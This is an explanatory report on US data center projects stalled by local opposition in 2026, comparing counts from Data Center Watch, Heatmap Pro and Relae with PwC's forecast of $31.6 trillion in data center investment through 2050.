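# Stalled US data center projects in 2026 and the forecast of $32 trillion in data center investment by 2050

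## What was reported in September 2026, and how a data center gets approved

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Data centers for artificial intelligence hold mostly specialised chips and draw very large amounts of power, so the industry measures them by their electricity demand, in megawatts or, for the largest, gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. The few companies that build and run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are called hyperscalers. In September 2026, two figures on data center construction appeared within three weeks of each other, one about local resistance in the United States and one about the worldwide cost.

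The first came from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It counted 45 US projects, worth $68 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed between April and June. Bloomberg reported the count on 21 September. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the 45 made up more than half of the large projects that the group began tracking in that quarter. The dollar figure is the sum of the projects' announced values. An announced value is the total investment a developer says a project will bring, usually spread over years and often never spent in full. A contested project is one that meets organised local opposition, whatever the outcome. It is blocked if officials refuse it, or if the developer withdraws or cancels it after opposition. It is delayed if opposition holds it up but the developer has not given it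 up. The spring total was lower than the January to March figure, which Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* had put at 75 projects and about $130 billion.

The other number comes from the consulting firm PwC, whose *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026), dated 2 September, forecasts $31.6 trillion of capital expenditure on data centers worldwide. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, here land, buildings, power equipment and chips. Repeated purchases of new chips account for most of the total. Annual spending would rise from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2050, and the United States would take 48% of the cumulative sum. PwC named "community consent" among the factors that will influence where the money is spent, but it ranked power first.

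On the day of the Bloomberg report, the technology site Tom's Hardware put both numbers in one headline. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, added that investment was "reportedly still on track to hit $32 trillion by 2050". Both parts of the headline need correcting. Data Center Watch had counted delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and a delayed project may only be waiting three months for a hearing. Tom's Hardware had made the same mistake about the first quarter. The headline of its *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* uses "successfully blocked", while the article itself uses "blocked or delayed". Other newsrooms chose softer words for the second quarter. Bloomberg's headline used "disrupted" and the Los Angeles Times's used "on hold", according to the press list in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

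"On track" refers to a projection that PwC had published nineteen days earlier, and nobody had measured progress against it since. The two sums also differ in scope, since one covers a single quarter in one country and the other covers 25 years in 46 countries and territories. How much a blocked or delayed project matters depends partly on how far along such projects usually are.

### From a land option to a hall full of chips

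The steps below follow the usual order, although developers run several of them at once and the rules differ from state to state.

A developer, either a hyperscaler or a firm that plans to lease the finished building to one, starts by securing land. Often it buys only an option, which is the right to buy the site at an agreed price within a set time and costs little compared with the project. The public may know nothing at this stage, because large developers often negotiate in secret with councils and planning authorities before they announce anything, according to *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026), a note from Uptime Intelligence, the research arm of the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry. Local opposition can still lead a developer to give up a site before any official vote. In January 2026 the developer Cloverleaf abandoned its plans in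 Greenleaf, Wisconsin, after residents and local officials publicly opposed them.

The next step is rezoning. American towns and counties divide their land into zones with different permitted uses, and a data center on farmland or near houses usually needs a zoning change. If the land is outside the city limits and the developer wants city services, the city may also need to annex it. Typically, an appointed planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, then an elected council or county board takes the final vote. Opponents have their best chance to stop a project at this stage, because the decision is public, local and political. In San Marcos, Texas, the council rejected a $1.5 billion campus for the second time even though the planning commission had recommended approval. In Fayetteville, Georgia, the planning commission turned down two data centers in one session.

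Developers withdraw many projects just before such a vote. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Natelli Investments withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications for a 250-megawatt campus in Wake County, North Carolina, which would have had six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on about 190 acres. Natelli blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction, but residents had also petitioned, protested and crowded public meetings, and either or both could explain the withdrawal. In October 2025, developers took a project off the council agenda in Matthews, near Charlotte, after Mayor John Higdon told them it faced unanimous defeat. Higdon told Fortune (2026) that messages from residents were "999 to one against" the project, which would have funded half the city's budget.

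A council can also stop every application at once with a moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals of new data centers. Monterey Park, California, adopted one for 45 days while it looked into a permanent ban, and New Orleans adopted one for a year. Some places act without a specific project to respond to. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium after developers had approached its neighbours, and Independence County, Arkansas, citing its water supply, passed one that runs through 2031. Data Center Watch found no specific proposal in either place. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reported that more than 300 local moratoriums existed by the end of October. Local governments passed 173 in June 2026 alone, compared with 8 in June 2025.

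Once the zoning is settled, the developer still needs permits for the building, for water and drainage, and for emissions from backup generators. Many places also require approval of an environmental review. State agencies share these decisions, and courts can reopen them. A very large campus proposed in Hermantown, Minnesota, was on hold at the start of 2026 because opponents had challenged the adequacy of the city's environmental review. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a New York executive order pausing environmental permits for larger facilities has delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity. Lawsuits can also help developers. Hill County, Texas, rescinded a one-year ban on data centers in rural areas after a developer sued, according to TechRadar.

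In a separate tax agreement, a local or state government forgoes part of the property or sales tax for some years in exchange for the investment. Refusing the agreement does not legally block the project, but it can make the project too expensive for the developer, and the vote gives opponents another public meeting at which to object. Voters can sometimes decide directly through ballot measures, which in 2026 dealt with zoning, noise limits, the financial guarantees attached to tax breaks, and whether new projects should need voter approval. *全美49个州爆发抗议*, from the Chinese finance publication 格隆 (2026), cites a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia of 41 measures in ten states on 3 November. Of these, 28 sought to restrict data centers and 13 to encourage them.

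A data center needs a grid connection, which is the approval and equipment from the utility or grid operator that let a site draw power. Engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load, and any missing equipment then has to be built. Residents have less direct control over this step than over zoning, but they can fight a new transmission line or substation. A developer that installs gas turbines on its own site to avoid the wait may also provoke new opposition. State governments can intervene as well. An audit ordered by Governor Greg Abbott, for example, is adding months to the wait for projects that seek to join the Texas grid. The causes of a delay can be hard to separate at this stage. In New Mexico, Oracle took steps to shield itself from the cost of delays to the $165 billion Project Jupiter, which Davis and Olson attribute to a combination of local opposition,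 permitting and power supply.

Construction and chip installation begin only after that, and they account for nearly all the spending. PwC puts chips and other computing equipment at 70% of data center investment today. Opponents can still sue at this stage, but the council has already voted and construction is under way.

Uptime Intelligence found that cancellations typically occur early, during land acquisition, zoning and planning. It described four cancelled projects and four unlikely to proceed from the first six weeks of 2026, and no developer had invested in physical infrastructure for any of them. The sample is small, but the finding fits the order of the steps, since the public votes come before the expensive purchases. When a council refuses a billion-dollar campus, the developer has generally lost its option payments, its fees to engineers and lawyers, and some time, but has not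 yet spent most of the announced billion.

### What the opponents object to

Electricity bills have become a leading complaint about data centers. A large data center may require new power plants, lines and substations, and unless regulators assign those costs to the data center, the utility can spread them over all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident who spoke against the Wake County project, said the cost of such improvements goes to "the consumers of the utility". Uptime Intelligence cites a Politico poll of US voters in which an extra $10 a month on energy bills halved support for a nearby data center.

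Water comes up nearly as often, because many facilities cool their chips by evaporating it. 格隆 cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that direct cooling will use 68 billion gallons a year nationwide by 2028, about as much as two million people use. That is modest for the whole United States, but one very large campus may still strain the supply in a dry county. Operators point to closed-loop systems, which reuse the same water, but critics answer that even these can strain a local supply at the scale of an AI campus. Neighbours also object to noise, air pollution, the loss of farmland or open country, and secrecy. Developers have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents learn of a project late and without its terms. Some states have begun to restrict the practice.

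In April 2026, the pollster Gallup asked opponents of AI data centers in their area to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Pollution, including noise, came up in 16% of responses. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher utility bills. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

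News reports often state that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center near their home, but they credit different pollsters. Rogelberg credits Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate publication Heatmap, while a later article in Fortune (2026) credits Gallup. Both are correct. Gallup's survey of 2 to 18 March found 71% opposed to an AI data center in their area, 48% strongly. Thubron's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reported in June that Heatmap Pro's own poll also found 71% opposed, 55% strongly. Heatmap Pro repeated the question in August through the polling firm Embold Research, which surveyed 2,045 registered voters and found three-quarters opposed. The wording had not changed since August 2025, when the public was about evenly split, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

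Other pollsters have found less opposition than Gallup. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed in a survey that ended in March, the same month Gallup found 71%. Annenberg's figure had risen to 61% by early summer. In August, a Public First poll for a technology policy think tank, described in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), found only 46% opposed. Support was about a quarter in both that poll and Gallup's, but the share of people who took neither side differed. In *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, Kennedy (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that many people remain unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. The rise within each pollster's own series is therefore better evidence than any single percentage. Most respondents are also giving a view of something they have not experienced. In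 a survey cited by Fortune, just 8% knew for certain that a data center stood near their home.

Opposition on this scale can end individual projects, but its effect on total capacity is much less clear. At the end of October, with all those moratoriums in force, SemiAnalysis still thought the industry might add more than 50 GW of US capacity in 2027, and construction on nearly half of that was well advanced. A refused site might never have found power or a tenant anyway, and its developer may build the same halls in the next county. The effect on AI therefore depends on the net loss of capacity, which is the computing capacity that developers never build, or build later, because of opposition, after subtracting what would have failed anyway and what they build elsewhere. The question is how large that loss is and how long the delays last.

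## Four views of how much local opposition matters

People who follow the industry held four main views in 2026 of how much local opposition matters. Some think it significantly slows construction. Others think the buildout is too large for local refusals to make a noticeable difference. A third view is that opposition moves projects and raises their cost without reducing the total built. A fourth is that shortages of power and chips limit construction before local opposition does. These views overlap, so an analyst can believe, for instance, that opposition matters little while power is scarce but will matter much more once power is available.

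### Opposition is a real brake

Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, bases much of the case on the fact that opposition no longer comes only from people who live beside a proposed site. Vila told Rogelberg in June that it had become part of the "general discourse, of American politics", with arguments against data centers on both the right and the left. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organisation NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups against unrestrained construction. Developers have meanwhile spread out from Northern Virginia and Northern California into rural counties that have little experience of large data centers. Vila finds that hearings there are more heated and harder for politicians and developers to manage. In some places, residents organised in response to a rumour, before anyone had filed a plan.

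Vila expects opponents to become more professional and to hire lawyers as well as fill town halls, but does not expect all construction to stop. In September, after the quarterly dollar total had fallen, Vila still pointed to new groups and a growing number of petition signatures, TechSpot reported. One quarterly fall does not refute an argument about how well opponents are organised, although several would weaken it.

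The journalist Robinson Meyer judges the effect of local opposition by project cancellations. In Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (October 2026), Meyer wrote that the backlash may be taking "a meaningful bite" out of the data center boom. Heatmap Pro's data suggest that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local backlash this year, though the opposition may not have caused every cancellation.

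Some of the most persuasive evidence that local opposition matters comes from people in the industry. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the large commercial real estate firm JLL, counted seven or eight recent deals in which opponents went door to door, handed out shirts or put signs in people's yards (Levy, 2026, *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*). "It's becoming a huge problem," he said. Maxx Kossof of the Missner Group, a Chicago developer, described colleagues who consider selling a site as soon as they have secured power for it, because they fear losing the zoning fight that comes next. In a securities filing in October 2025, Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among its operational risks. The filing is weaker evidence than the accounts of people who arrange these deals, because companies disclose many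 risks that never do them much harm.

Elected officials who expect to lose their seats over a project have little reason to approve it, even if the developer offers the town more money. In Matthews, North Carolina, half the city's budget was at stake, but Mayor John Higdon told Levy that every council member who voted for the project "would no longer be in office". Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, quoted an expert who said in August that community opposition had accelerated over the previous six months and had "slowed down approvals". Uptime Intelligence had already concluded in February that campaigners were making progress with political decision-makers.

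Campaigners agree that they are having an effect, and they welcome it. "There's so much power in this fight," the campaigner Saul Levin told Hayes (2026) in *How Communities Are Fighting AI Data Centers and Winning*, a podcast episode from the left-wing outlet Truthout. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, found that these local fights had given the climate movement new energy while its wider programme was stalled. Bryce Gustafson of the Indianapolis-based Citizens Action Coalition told Levy that the resistance was the biggest local pushback in Indiana in 16 years of such work. Gustafson had counted more than a dozen projects there that lost rezoning petitions. Campaigners have good reason to publicise their victories, since a movement that seems to be winning recruits more easily. They are also poorly placed to know whether a developer who lost a vote built elsewhere.

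### The buildout goes on regardless

Lichtenberg (2026) made the opposing case in May in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, arguing that hyperscalers are building to meet existing demand. Customers had already signed contracts for much of the capacity, and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not get enough computing power to serve their own users. That month the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecasts of hyperscaler spending for 2026 and 2027, just after a quarter with a record number of cancellations. As an example of demand prevailing over opposition, Lichtenberg cites Saline, Michigan, where construction of a data center began weeks after residents voted against it.

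On this view, a record number of cancellations may even be a sign of growth. *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, presented this as the upside of the backlash, which it said was possible only because the boom is so large. If developers propose three times as many projects and councils refuse the same share, both refusals and approvals triple. The number of refusals is therefore a poor guide to the pace of construction without the number of proposals.

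Those who track construction tend to be calm about local opposition. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* accepts that the delays and moratoriums are real but says they "are not the whole story". In August, Vincent (2026) reviewed research from Synergy Research, JLL and the Uptime Institute in *Reports* and found that AI demand, construction and capital were all still accelerating. Davis and Olson reached the same judgement at the end of October, writing that the buildout "surges on".

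Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* supports this view. The three projects total 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to come online in 2027, and the article quotes a description of the bans as "much more bark than bite". Some of the bans, like Harpersville's, had no project to stop, which helps explain the gap. But the comparison covers only formal bans, and the developers in Matthews lost their site without one.

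The hyperscalers Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the effect of community pushback, so the argument relies mostly on what they spend. The industry's political spending complicates that argument. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reported that Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the industry's political fund Leading the Future, had $50 million ready to defend data centers in key states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The campaign suggests that the industry is not indifferent to refusals, though the sum is tiny compared with the cost of one large campus and may be just an inexpensive precaution.

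Lichtenberg also pointed out that hyperscalers are vulnerable because they have committed to very large leases that have yet to begin, and those contracts assume that developers will finish particular sites by particular dates. A refusal can therefore hurt one company badly even if the industry's total hardly changes. Lichtenberg thought hyperscalers could absorb the friction "for now" but warned that this might change if the number of organised groups and cancellations kept growing.

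### Opposition moves projects and raises their cost

A developer selling computing capacity does not need any particular site. For a hyperscaler, Lichtenberg wrote, a blocked permit in rural Virginia is "a routing problem, not a stop sign". The phrase is Lichtenberg's, not an executive's. Many towns compete for investment, and some have benefited from data centers. The investor Gavin Baker, who published a six-part case for them in August, cited Quincy, Washington, where they account for more than half of the local property-tax base.

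Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, an article on a market review by the real estate firm CBRE, reported that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia in construction in the first half of 2026, and that local approvals had joined power and fiber-optic connections among developers' concerns. This is consistent with developers relocating projects, but regional totals do not show whether a project refused in one state moved to another. Developers may also have chosen Atlanta for its power supply or its customers.

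Relocating a project also gets harder as more places refuse data centers. *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, describes the demand for data centers as "not discretionary" but finds that local resistance increasingly delays projects and "narrows the set of politically viable sites". Vila's account of rural counties also suggests that a developer who leaves a hostile suburb may face an even angrier hearing in the next place.

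The other half of the view is that developers can often buy consent, or at least improve their chances of getting it. According to Heatmap News' *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, Microsoft pledged in early 2026 to pay more for the electricity its data centers use. Baker wants utilities to charge large users special rates that cover the new power plants and grid equipment they need, and wants officials to require closed-loop cooling or recycled water in new projects. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, told Heatmap News that people who live near data centers need to "more tangibly feel the benefits". Other industry allies are urging developers to talk to residents earlier and to pay for community projects.

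Concessions like these probably raise the cost of a project only slightly. PwC estimates that computing equipment accounts for 70% of the spending, so paying 10% more for everything else adds only 3% to the total. Higher electricity rates are an additional expense, but a company with customers waiting can usually afford them.

But conditions can become prohibitive. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025, although developers had shown no real interest in the county. Jon Green, a member of its Board of Supervisors, told Heatmap News that the county might require 40 wind turbines and 160 acres of solar panels for a data center, and doubted that the project would then "pencil out". If many counties set terms like that, less capacity would be built, and this view would be hard to distinguish from Vila's.

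### Power, equipment and chips run out first

A data center cannot open until everything it needs is in place. If a zoning dispute delays a project by one year, the grid connection takes four years, and the developer can pursue both at once, settling the dispute sooner would not bring the opening forward. By this reasoning, local opposition can be widespread and sincere, and can win many votes, but seldom determine when capacity comes online.

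Lichtenberg reported that in May Moody's considered semiconductor shortages a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, with prices for the two main kinds of memory chip forecast to rise by more than 50% in a single quarter. In August, Korolov (2026) found in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that power and other constraints were delaying even more projects worldwide than moratoriums were. Data Center Watch acknowledged in its first-quarter report that an ageing grid, the availability of utilities and the burden of regulation also hold projects up.

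Some energy analysts take local opposition seriously. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline Climate had found few outright cancellations and that most of the troubled projects in its database were only late. But Sightline analyst Wang expected new moratorium proposals to "meaningfully increase the risk" that developers would delay, withdraw or cancel projects. Gearino (2026), in *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*, listed community acceptance as a difficulty along with energy supply and whether the business itself is sound. If AI companies cannot earn enough to pay for the capacity, some of the refused projects would have failed even with permits and power.

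Kossof's experience is the best argument against the view that power is the main constraint. Developers prize a site with power above almost any other, but as Kossof told Levy, "it's futile because you might not get the zoning". The council can block a project even where the grid can supply it. Some refusals also outlast shortages. Chip makers can expand production within a few years, but a county that has rezoned its farmland to keep out data centers may stay closed for longer.

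Scarce power also increases local opposition by raising electricity bills. Heatmap News found that areas with rising bills are more likely to ban or restrict data centers. Aurora, Illinois, for example, imposed a 180-day moratorium in autumn 2025 after residents complained about their bills, among other things. A project that loses its rezoning vote for this reason is recorded as blocked by opposition, although the power shortage came first.

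### Trump's remarks and the claim of Chinese influence

President Trump has used parts of two of these arguments. At a White House event in August, he said that a town that turned down a data center would be "left behind because there are plenty of places that want it", Common Dreams reported. On 31 August, he wrote on Truth Social that the only reason for a community not to want data centers was a wish to end up "backwards and poor". The Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* quotes the rest of the post, in which he repeated that "plenty of other places" want data centers and warned, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame."

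If plenty of other places want the projects, a town's refusal only moves them elsewhere. The warning makes sense only if so many towns refuse that developers run out of willing ones. Others in the administration have been more guarded. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has noted the anger in rural communities, according to Spotlight PA, but has called concerns about the facilities "overblown".

Trump also promised towns lower taxes and "jobs all over the place". Data center spending has been one of the main supports of US growth in 2026, but the local gain is smaller. A $10 billion campus in Lebanon, Indiana, for example, employs more than 4,000 workers at the height of construction but only about 300 permanent staff (Gioino, 2026, *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’*). This mismatch between national benefits and local burdens helps explain why candidates from both parties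 distanced themselves from data centers before the midterm elections.

Trump has shifted on whether China is behind the opposition to data centers. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed the opposition partly on foreign money and said that "foreign-directed propaganda" was bombarding any place that tried to build. On 4 June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee warned that China was behind a campaign against data centers. Trump rejected that claim the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). By 31 August, he was writing that China "could not be happier" with the movement, and on 10 September he told the Fox News host Laura Ingraham that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing".

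The claim is partly plausible. China would clearly benefit if its main rival in AI built less. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that people linked to the Chinese Communist Party had aggressively amplified American critics of data centers while Beijing subsidised its own construction. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, reported that roughly 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm had tried to turn Americans against AI. In June, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write content against data centers. The company thought a private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients had probably run them, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Brumfiel also found wealthy investors who said particular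 groups were Chinese-funded but could not directly link opponents of their own projects to China.

In a September fact-check for PolitiFact, *Did Chinese influence shape US opposition to data centers?*, Tuquero (2026) concluded that influence campaigns exist but that Trump and other Republicans exaggerate their impact on the movement. The movement covers the whole political spectrum and nearly every state. A summary of the article in News Room America's *Media Monitor* (2026) gives the experts' reasons. Darren Linvill, who studies online manipulation at Clemson University, noted that Chinese state media mostly praise Chinese AI and spend little effort attacking American data centers. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations thought foreign actors were exploiting an existing dispute, and added that "evidence of an attempt is not evidence of success". Even Sam Lyman, who wrote a report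 on Chinese influence for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, has acknowledged "there is an organic opposition".

PolitiFact's conclusion fits what happens at the hearings, where residents of one township object to one project and its effect on their wells or bills. The source of the opposition also affects how long it is likely to last. A movement that depended on foreign accounts might fade once platforms removed those accounts, but residents who worry about electricity bills will probably keep objecting until developers or regulators change who pays.

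### Where the four views disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what the counts measure. For the third quarter of 2026, Heatmap Pro put cancelled investment at about $130 billion, while *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gave $64 billion for projects halted that quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reported that another tracker, Relae, had counted 16 stopped projects. Meyer's argument that opposition has a meaningful effect is much stronger if the higher figure is right and if opposition, rather than a missing tenant or power line, ended most of those projects.

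People who expect the buildout to continue despite local opposition often cite long-range forecasts such as PwC's. A forecast supports their view only if the forecaster considered what would happen if communities refused projects. If the forecaster assumed that developers would find enough sites to meet demand, the total is not evidence that they will.

Neither a dollar total nor a list of bans can show how much computing capacity has been lost to local opposition. CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant in mid-2026, despite record construction. Vacancy that low could reflect demand strong enough to overcome any obstacle, or it could reflect limits on supply. Estimating the loss requires knowing what else was holding the projects back, and whether each refused site would have had power and chips on the date its developer promised.

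A blocked project is lost only if its developer can't find another site. That may depend more on state governments than on towns, because a developer blocked in one county can move to another, but a statewide halt closes every county. Governor Abbott of Texas, who backs Trump, announced a moratorium until regulators complete the state's audit, according to Spotlight PA.

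## What the counts of stalled projects measure

Data Center Watch, Heatmap Pro and Relae (a climate-solutions company called Carbon Direct until recently) keep running counts of US data center projects that stalled after local opposition. Data Center Watch includes projects that are only delayed, Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations, and Relae leaves out most smaller data centers. All three add up the projects' announced values, not actual losses.

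### How Data Center Watch finds and classifies projects

Data Center Watch calls itself a "boutique research firm" and its work "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". Its funder, 10a Labs, provides research and analysis for AI companies, as the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out. Data Center Watch gives away a page of findings from each report and sells the rest. It charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025 and gives prices for its latest in-depth reports on request. A firm that sells reports on political risk has some interest in the risk looking large. The same is true of Heatmap Pro, a subscription service, and to a lesser degree of Relae, which published its data along with a risk framework for developers. This is a reason to check their figures, but it isn't evidence that any of these firms inflates its numbers.

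Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, from spring 2025, gives the fullest public account of the method. The researchers started with the 28 states where American hyperscalers had projects of more than 50 megawatts in planning or development. They searched local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements for organised opposition and recorded what became of each project. Their broad definition of opposition includes campaigns against a power line or power plant that a data center would need, and campaigns for taxes or rules that would raise its costs.

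The group counts a project as delayed if its timetable slips because of a lawsuit, a temporary denial or a longer regulatory review. If a developer revives a blocked project, the group moves it to the delayed column. If the developer withdraws and then proposes something similar at a nearby site, the group counts the new proposal as a separate project.

The free summaries of later reports do not define terms or list projects, and they give a single total for blocked and delayed projects. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which projects make up the $68 billion for spring 2026, what makes a project large enough to track, or whether a project delayed for six months counts in both quarters. Neither TechSpot nor 金融界's *美国数据中心建设遭遇民间抵制，二季度680亿美元项目受阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report, separates blocked from delayed projects in the $68 billion. The split could matter a great deal, since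 projects that were only delayed made up 72% of the money in the 2025 report.

That report did list its 16 projects, so anyone can check the sum. A few large projects make up most of the total. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a $24.7 billion development that opponents were fighting in court, accounts for 38% of the $64 billion. A $14 billion campus outside Phoenix, planned by the developer Tract, accounts for nearly four-fifths of the value counted as blocked. The report counted the full $14 billion even though Tract, which withdrew the plan in May 2024, announced a similar project in the same area three months later, this time with the mayor's support.

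By the time the report came out, local officials in Fort Worth, Santa Clara and Powhatan County, Virginia, had already voted for projects it listed as delayed, although the Fort Worth developer still needed approval for its site plan. The Santa Clara project lost five months, and its listed value of $79 million is the price of the property, not the cost of the data center. Three other delayed projects, two of them Amazon's, have no listed value and add nothing to the total. Data Center Watch described each project's status openly, but the headline total could mislead readers because it counts a five-month wait in California the same way as the outcome in Peculiar, Missouri, where the city removed data centers from its zoning code.

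### The three sets of totals

Heatmap Pro's staff continuously survey public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and count projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch would classify most of these as blocked. Heatmap News published the service's dollar totals in October 2026 and considered them probably too low, because only about 60% of data center projects disclose a planned investment. The totals also leave out some projects held up by statewide halts.

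Relae's method dates from July 2026, when the company was still called Carbon Direct. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) lists only projects with at least 100 megawatts of announced demand or an explicit AI purpose. Opposition had to be the direct cause of the denial, political reversal or stall. The list excludes projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble getting a grid connection, and projects without enough public documentation.

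| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2023 to March 2025 | Blocked and delayed | 16 | $64 billion ($18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed) |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2025 | Blocked and delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked and delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked and delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
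| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked and delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | No figure published with the total | $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | Cancelled | No figure published with the total | About $130 billion |
| Relae | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Blocked, withdrawn and stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
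| Relae | July to September 2026 | Denied, banned or withdrawn | 16 | $64 billion |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added. The $98 billion in Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* is part of the 2025 total, which its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives as at least $156 billion in one place and $152 billion in another. The figure of 48 projects comes from Vila, as reported by Fortune (2026). The table shows $64 billion twice by coincidence, since the two sums cover different years and come from different trackers.

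Subtracting spring 2025 from the full-year figures leaves 28 projects and about $58 billion for the other three quarters combined. Yet Data Center Watch reported that local groups' activity accelerated sharply in the second half of that year. A quarter's dollar total seems to depend more on whether it includes a few very large projects than on how active opponents are. The average value per project also fell, from $4.9 billion in spring 2025 to $1.5 billion a year later. Opponents may be taking on smaller projects, or the list may now include more projects without a disclosed value, which would lower the average.

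The trackers are not independent of one another either, so when two of them agree, they may be repeating the same count. Gutierrez used Data Center Watch as a source. Gutierrez's report also gives six cancellations for 2024 and 25 for 2025, the same figures that Uptime Intelligence attributes to Heatmap, and "more than 20" for the first months of 2026. These total more than 50, but Gutierrez's own list has only 46 projects, so the yearly figures probably came from Heatmap Pro.

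### The fall in spring and the rise in summer

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the number of stalled projects in Data Center Watch's count fell by 40%, and their total value fell by almost half. In its free material, the group has not explained the drop. One possible reason is that the first quarter was unusually busy politically. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year, according to Data Center Watch, and many legislative sessions wound down in the second quarter. Developers may also have proposed fewer projects in hostile counties, leaving fewer to block.

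Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups rose from 142 in its 2025 report to 188 by that June, 396 at the end of the year and 833 by March 2026, according to an earlier version of its first-quarter summary. Some of that growth may reflect a wider search, because the original count covered only 28 states. The count in the second-quarter report was 843, about 1% higher. Vila was right that new groups were still forming, but the rapid growth had stopped, at least for one quarter.

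Petition signatures kept rising. There were about 235,000 in the first quarter. In the second, a single petition against a Tennessee project drew more than 500,000, over a third of that quarter's total on Change.org. Anyone anywhere can sign an online petition, so it is weaker evidence of local opposition than a crowded hearing.

The only evidence so far that cancellations rose between spring and summer comes from Heatmap Pro. It recorded about as much cancelled investment in the third quarter as in the previous six months combined, and more than in all of 2025. Relae recorded 16 stopped projects in the third quarter, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, but it did not compare the quarter with the spring. Data Center Watch released its first-quarter report in June and its second-quarter report in September, so its third-quarter figure would be due around December.

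Heatmap Pro's total for that quarter is also about twice Relae's. Relae's exclusion of smaller data centers probably explains little of the difference, because small projects add little money. Its stricter test of cause could explain more. Heatmap Pro counts projects cancelled after sustained opposition, while Relae requires evidence that the opposition caused the cancellation, so a very large project that lost both a hearing and its power supply might appear only in Heatmap Pro's count. Heatmap Pro also surveys officials directly, so it may hear of cancellations that newspapers don't report. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion each, and four or five missing projects of $15 billion each would close the gap. Only a comparison of the two project lists could show which explanation is right.

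Heatmap Pro's numbers also fit poorly with its earlier work. If $260 billion in projects was cancelled by September, half of it in the third quarter, then $130 billion was cancelled in the first six months. Heatmap Pro had put first-quarter cancellations at $41.7 billion, which leaves about $88 billion for the second quarter. Cancellations would then have doubled in the second quarter, while Data Center Watch's total nearly halved. They would also have exceeded that total, even though it includes delays. Projects that were delayed in winter and cancelled in spring might explain part of the difference between the two counts.

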